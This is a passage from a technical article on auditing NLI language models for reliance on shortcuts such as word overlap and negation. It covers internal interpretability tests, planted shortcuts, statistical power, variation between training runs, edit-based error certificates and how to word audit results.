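Switching off the heads reduced the average loss from the misleading name from 30 points to 6, although the name still caused a loss of about 11 points on negative reviews. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so this did far less unintended harm than LEACE did in BERT. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for those switched off. A name is easy to target because it occupies a few known words. Word overlap, by contrast, depends on both sentences,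 and Bhaskar and colleagues' results suggest that its circuit may also be useful.

Sparse autoencoders could help when nobody knows which shortcut to trace. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a model's internal vector from a few features in a large dictionary, and people can often describe what a feature responds to. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a standard test of this approach. The researchers train a linear classifier to predict a person's profession from a language model's representations, using data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. They then find the features that represent gender, set them to zero and train a new classifier.

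Features found this way may not mean the same thing on other data. Lee and colleagues, in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a refusal feature that researchers identified in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also describe training data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so nobody can tell whether a component detects "doctor" or "male". A feature found in SNLI might likewise respond to the word "nobody" or to contradiction itself, and only examples with one but not the other could show which.

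### What internal tests add to behavioral ones

Internal tests can detect changes that challenge sets miss. In Mendelson and Belinkov's MNLI experiments, several debiased models did no better than ordinary BERT on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but negation was easier to extract from all of these models than from BERT. This matters most if someone plans to reuse the model. High compression means that a new classifier needs few examples to learn the property, so retraining the final layer on data with the same cue could quickly bring the shortcut back. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test whether this happens.

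Circuit analysis can also explain a behavioral result. If editing a hypothesis changes the model's answer, an auditor can copy internal values between the original and edited runs to find which components contribute to the change. The same components may respond to wordings that the edits did not cover, which gives the auditor new inputs to test.

Lee and colleagues argue that an internal explanation should count as an evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For example, an auditor might claim that certain heads in a debiased NLI model carry the remaining overlap shortcut. If so, switching those heads off should make the model respond less to edits that remove overlap, but not to edits that change the correct label. If both responses shrink, the heads also carry part of the core feature.

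## How far a clean audit can be trusted

An audit is clean if none of its tests finds reliance on a listed shortcut. A model can get this result because it uses none of those shortcuts or because the tests are too weak to detect the ones it uses. To judge how likely the second explanation is, an auditor can run the same audit on a model known to use a shortcut.

### Planting a shortcut for the audit to find

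Researchers have already used planted shortcuts to test debiasing and attribution methods. Planted shortcuts can also test a whole audit, from the search for candidate shortcuts to the final measurements. One person adds a cue to the NLI training data, for example by starting most entailed hypotheses with "Note that", and debiases a model against word overlap in the usual way. An auditor who doesn't know about the cue then lists candidates and measures the model's reliance on each. Because the debiasing targets overlap, the planted cue represents a substituted shortcut.

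Missing a planted cue is a failure of the audit only if the model uses that cue. Whoever planted it should therefore check this first, by adding the cue to held-out examples at random and seeing whether the predictions follow it. Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to photographs of cats and dogs, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. In the three training runs checked for shortcut use, the network used six of the eight every time, but clearly used the faint stripes only once.

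The auditor should also receive some models trained on data where the cue is equally common with every label, without knowing which models these are. If the auditor reports that one of them relies on the cue, that is a false alarm. In one of Alavi's image experiments, the test for shortcuts compared each edit with a slight blur or change of brightness. It wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another. It confirmed none of them after Alavi used the placebo edits as the comparison instead.

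In the experiment with eight shortcuts, the audit's result also depended on what it measured. One version set each shortcut at random and counted how often the network's answer changed. The answer changed in at most 1.3% of cases, because the other seven shortcuts usually outweighed the changed one. This version found no shortcuts in three of five runs, one in another, and all eight in the remaining run. A second version measured the change in the network's log-odds and found all eight in every run. An audit that records only changed labels can therefore find no shortcuts in a model that has several strong ones.

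Audits can also be tested on ordinary BERT, without planting a shortcut, because earlier experiments established that it uses word overlap and negation after training on MNLI. *UNMASK* rediscovered both. In an automated search by Alavi, a language model compared pairs that were hard for BERT with pairs that BERT labelled correctly and confidently, then proposed what distinguished them. Over five runs, the search confirmed factors such as sentence complexity and emotive language but never overlap or negation, even though these BERT models got only about 20% of the HANS non-entailments right.

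The search had evidence that negation was a shortcut, but the language model mostly turned such evidence into descriptions of style. In one run, "no" appeared in 46% of the hypotheses that BERT confidently labelled as contradictions and in 4% of the hard ones. The search never proposed overlap, because its word counts covered one sentence at a time and the language model did not identify the relation between the two sentences.

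### Varying the planted shortcut

Planting a single cue tests only whether the audit can find that cue. To learn where the audit starts to fail, the auditor needs several models in which the cue's strength, frequency and form vary separately.

Strength is how often the cue points to the correct label when it occurs. With two labels, a cue that is right 95% of the time adds 2.9 to the log-odds, one that is right 80% of the time adds 1.4, and one that is right 60% of the time adds 0.4. Frequency is the share of training examples that contain the cue. If the search for candidates uses a sample of 5,000 pairs, as in *UNMASK*, a cue with a frequency of 1% appears in about 50 of them, and one with 0.1% in about five. A strong cue may affect the model and still be too rare for the search to find.

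The shortcut's form is the hardest property to vary well. The series should include an added phrase, a cue that depends on both sentences (such as whether they start with the same word), and a cue without any fixed wording (such as a formal style). A pipeline that expresses every candidate as a line of code will probably find the first two and miss the third. Added phrases may also be unusually easy to spot. A more natural method is to create a shortcut without changing any sentence, for instance by deleting training pairs until most of the remaining past-tense hypotheses are entailments.

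### What a detection rate means

Suppose an auditor examines 20 models that use a planted shortcut and finds it in 16. The observed detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could be as low as 60% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If the auditor found the shortcut in all 20 models, the lower limit would still be only 86%. Raising it to 95% would require testing 59 models and finding the shortcut in all of them.

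The detection rate is the probability of finding a shortcut that exists. It is not the probability that a model with a clean audit has no shortcut, which also depends on how likely a shortcut was beforehand. If the auditor initially puts that chance at 60%, and the audit detects 80% of such shortcuts and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean result still has one is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4} = 23\%.$$

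With a detection rate of 60%, it would be 38%. Both figures apply only to shortcuts similar to the planted ones. Someone had to think of every planted shortcut, so the detection rate probably overstates how well the audit finds shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

### How many pairs a negative result needs

In *UNMASK*, one MNLI pattern (words such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis) failed the test for reliance with only 27 usable pairs. The paper gives the test's power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size, as 0.34. This assumes an effect size of $d = 0.316$, where $d$ is the average change in probability divided by the standard deviation of the changes. For a paired t-test, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately

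$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + 0.84}{d}\right)^2 + \frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}^2}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance threshold and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 2.58 for 0.01. This gives 81 pairs at 0.05 and 121 at 0.01. The reported power of 0.34 fits a threshold of 0.05, but the pipeline used 0.01, at which the power was only about 0.15. The pairs came from a sample of 5,000, and MNLI's training set is nearly 80 times as large, so finding 121 should have been possible.

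*UNMASK* argues that the small effect and a confidence interval that includes zero are consistent with BERT not using the pattern, but they are equally consistent with BERT using it. The average change was −7.4 points, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about −17 to +2. That interval includes effects larger than any the paper confirmed on MNLI.

RoBERTa may still use two of the three patterns it supposedly ignores, because the tests were too small to reliably detect effects of the size observed. They used 75 and 47 pairs, but 80% power at the 0.01 threshold would require about 300 pairs each.

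Showing that reliance is negligible requires a different test. The auditor chooses the smallest change that would matter, such as 3 points, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. If the changes vary as much as they did for this pattern, with a standard deviation of about 23 points, and the true average is zero, the auditor needs about 520 pairs for an 80% chance that a 90% interval falls within that range. Showing negligible reliance on all of ten cues requires more pairs per cue, because if ten independent tests each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%. Raising that overall chance to 80% would take about 940 pairs per cue.

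### Variation between training runs

Testing on more pairs doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. In *UNMASK*, BERT trained with product of experts averaged 54.3% on conflicting lexical-overlap cases, but its three runs ranged from 37% to 75%, so a 95% confidence interval for the average is about 7% to 100%. With this much variation, it would take about 17 runs to estimate the average to within ten points and about 60 to get within five.

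Ordinary training is just as variable. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| HANS, conflicting lexical-overlap cases | 5 | 55 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0.0 | 66.2 |

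On average, two of the models gave the same label on 93.1% of the MNLI examples, so neither accuracy nor agreement on ordinary data would have revealed these differences. Accuracy varied mostly in one of the six main categories of HANS and was fairly consistent in the other five.

An average over training runs can also match none of the individual models. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the 100 models form two groups, one that uses syntax with some success and one that treats sentences much like bags of words. The groups occupy separate regions of low loss, so a run that settles in one is unlikely to move to the other. If a fifth of all runs produced bag-of-words models, an auditor who checked three runs would miss them 51% of the time. The auditor would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing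 at least one.

How much variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. An auditor judging one trained model can test it directly, and the results of other runs don't make those measurements less certain. But claiming that a debiasing method works, or estimating a detection rate from planted shortcuts, requires many runs because the conclusion applies to models the auditor hasn't tested.

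### A certificate for a family of edits

Alavi derives an upper limit on a model's error when a known family of edits changes its inputs. A model can mislabel a correctly edited pair only if it mislabelled the original or if the edit changed its prediction, so its error on edited pairs is at most its ordinary error plus the rate at which its predictions change.

That rate needs a correction, because the person or program checking the edits sometimes accepts one that changed the correct label. If such edits happen to leave the predictions unchanged, they make the model look more stable than it is. Dividing by the share of accepted edits that really preserve the label allows for the worst case. With a confidence level of $1-\alpha$ and $\tau$ types of edit, the limit is

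$$\text{error} \;\le\; \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\alpha)}{2n_0}} + \max_t \frac{\hat\Gamma_t + \sqrt{\ln(3\tau/\alpha)/(2n_t)}}{1-\bar\delta_t}.$$

Here $\hat e$ is the error on $n_0$ ordinary labelled examples, and $\hat\Gamma_t$ is the share of $n_t$ accepted edits of type $t$ that change the prediction. People check a further sample of accepted edits to obtain $\bar\delta_t$, an upper confidence limit on the share that changed the correct label. The square roots allow for sampling error.

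This example uses a hypothetical NLI classifier and two types of edit. One randomly adds or removes a negation word, and the other randomly raises or lowers word overlap. Neither changes the correct label. The confidence level is 95%.

| Quantity | Sample | Measured (%) | With sampling allowance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 9,815 pairs | 16.0 | 17.4 |
| Predictions changed by negation edits | 2,000 edits | 6.0 | 9.5 |
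| Predictions changed by overlap edits | 2,000 edits | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Wrongly accepted edits, each type | 10 of 200 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Overlap edits have the larger effect, so they set the limit at 17.4% + 12.5%/0.90 = 31.3%. The measured values without sampling allowances would give 25.5%. Smaller checks give looser limits. If people had examined only 50 edits of each type and found five wrong, the limit would be 25% on wrongly accepted edits and 34% on the error.

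The calculation is valid only if the auditor did not use the same data to choose the model or the edits. The pairs with valid, accepted edits must also be representative of ordinary pairs. If a checker accepts edits only for pairs that the model gets wrong, and the edits never change a prediction, the model's error on the edited pairs is 100%, but the formula gives little more than the model's error on ordinary pairs. The edits in *UNMASK* would not qualify, because they only remove patterns from pairs that already have them.

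In Alavi's tests, which used simulated data and images, the limit always held but was loose. For photographs of birds, the limit was between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured error was below 2%.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate does not cover shortcuts outside the family of edits. If the classifier in the example had started to use hypothesis length, the limit of 31.3% would not apply to examples where length misleads.

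A clean audit also covers only one edit per example. Alavi gives a case in which the core feature has weight 1 and two shortcuts have weight 0.8 each. If all three point to the correct label, reversing either shortcut leaves a positive score of $1 + 0.8 - 0.8 = 1$, so the prediction stays the same. Reversing both gives $1 - 0.8 - 0.8 = -0.6$, so the prediction is wrong. Testing each edit alone would change no predictions, although the model fails whenever both shortcuts point to the wrong label.

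The third gap is that the certificate limits error on randomly edited examples, but not on data where a shortcut is reversed, so that it usually or always points to the wrong label. A random edit leaves a two-valued cue pointing to the correct label about half of the time, so a two-label model that always follows the cue would be wrong on about 50% of the edited examples. The same model would be wrong on 100% of a test set like the conflicting half of HANS.

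### When wrongly accepted edits enter the training data

Developers often train on edited examples as well, so a wrongly accepted edit can harm the model in addition to distorting a measurement. Pairing a changed meaning with the old label trains the model to rely less on meaning, while any shortcut that the edits don't cover still predicts the label.

Alavi calculates how many such errors a linear classifier can tolerate. Suppose the core feature is right with probability $p$, and $q$ is the probability that the uncovered shortcuts together give to a label when they all point to it. If a share $\delta$ of the edits is wrong, the core feature matches the training label with probability $p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$. The classifier follows the core feature on every group only while this exceeds $q$, so $\delta$ must stay below

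$$\delta^* = \frac{p-q}{2p-1}.$$

If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the edits cover every shortcut, $q$ is 0.5 and the classifier tolerates up to 50% wrong edits. With one uncovered shortcut that is right 80% of the time, the tolerance drops to 12.5%. A second uncovered shortcut that is right 60% of the time lowers the tolerance to 5.4%. By comparison, the reviewer in *UNMASK* rejected 10% of the NLI edits on a strict reading, though the developers kept those edits out of training.

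Experiments on bird photographs confirmed the danger. With edits that covered the background but not the watermark, 5% of wrong edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted that up to 10% wrong edits would be tolerable, but after seeing this result lowered the limit to 3% to account for one class making up only 21% of the data. Checking a sample of 50 edits of each type was enough to discard the faulty type. The full procedure's worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with that check and 85.6% without it.

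The edits most relevant to known shortcuts may also be the most likely to change the correct label. Alavi had a language model rewrite MNLI pairs in 12 ways and used a second NLI model to look for changed labels. Lengthening the hypothesis and adding a negation raised disagreement by more than six points, while the other rewrites raised it by about two points at most. A program that searched for the rewrites with the greatest effect on BERT's predictions chose the lengthened hypotheses first in every run. Auditors who search for the most damaging edits may likewise select ones that change the correct label, since such edits should change the prediction.

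### Why the data alone cannot identify the shortcut

Even with unlimited data and perfect measurements, an auditor needs to know which feature should determine the answer. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that input-label pairs alone cannot settle this. Their example has two features, and a label that matches the first 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time. The data combine two equally large sources, but nobody recorded which example came from which source. Two accounts fit these data exactly:

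| | The first feature is the core | The second feature is the core |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the label | The first feature, with 25% noise | The second feature, with 15% noise |
| How often the shortcut matches the label in each source | 80% and 90% | 80% and 70% |
| Both features match the label | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Only the first matches | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Only the second matches | 21.25% | 21.25% |
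| Neither matches | 3.75% | 3.75% |

Lin and colleagues tested the consequences on coloured images of digits. In one version of the task, shape was the core feature and colour was the shortcut, and the other version reversed these roles. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training | Test accuracy, shape is the core (%) | Test accuracy, colour is the core (%) |
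|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, which infers groups from an early model | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, given the source of each example | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL appears to remove a shortcut in the first task but removes the core feature in the second. Its success depends on the early model having learned the shortcut, which is an assumption about the task. IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. It succeeded in both tasks because it had additional information.

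Alavi proves a related result for two features. On examples where the features disagree, the correct labels under one account are the reverse of those under the other, so any classifier's two accuracies add up to 100% and it cannot do well under both.

For NLI, the outside knowledge is the definition of entailment, which an auditor uses when writing labels for a challenge set or deciding whether an edit has kept the correct label. People rarely disagree about whether the word "nobody" should settle the answer, so the theorem does not make every finding doubtful. But it does mean that a fully automatic audit needs a source for this knowledge, usually a language model that checks the labels and may share the shortcuts of the model under test.

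### Wording the result

The wording of a result should match the evidence behind it. This table lists the claims roughly from easiest to hardest to support, and each applies to one trained model unless otherwise stated.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Agrees less often with this bias model" | Agreement before and after on the same examples, with all accuracies |
| "Less reliant on word overlap than before debiasing" | A smaller response to overlap edits than in a model trained with the same settings, and an undiminished response to edits that change the correct label |
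| "No large increase in reliance on negation or length" | The same comparison for both cues, with intervals that exclude an increase of a stated size |
| "Reliance on negation is below 3 points" | An interval that lies entirely between −3 and +3 points, enough pairs, and a check that no strong shortcut is hiding the effect |
| "No reliance found among these ten shortcuts" | The full list, an interval of this kind for each shortcut, and the detection rate for planted shortcuts |
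| "Error of at most 31% under these edits, applied one at a time" | A certificate based on fresh data and edits checked by people |
| "This method reduces reliance on word overlap" | Results from many training runs, including the worst |
| "The model uses no shortcuts" | No available evidence is sufficient |

A non-significant result on 27 pairs supports none of these claims and is accurately reported as "not enough data to tell". A fuller statement for an invented model might read: "In this model, none of the ten listed shortcuts changed the label probabilities by more than 3 points on average. The same audit detected 16 of 20 planted shortcuts but missed all three that depended on writing style."
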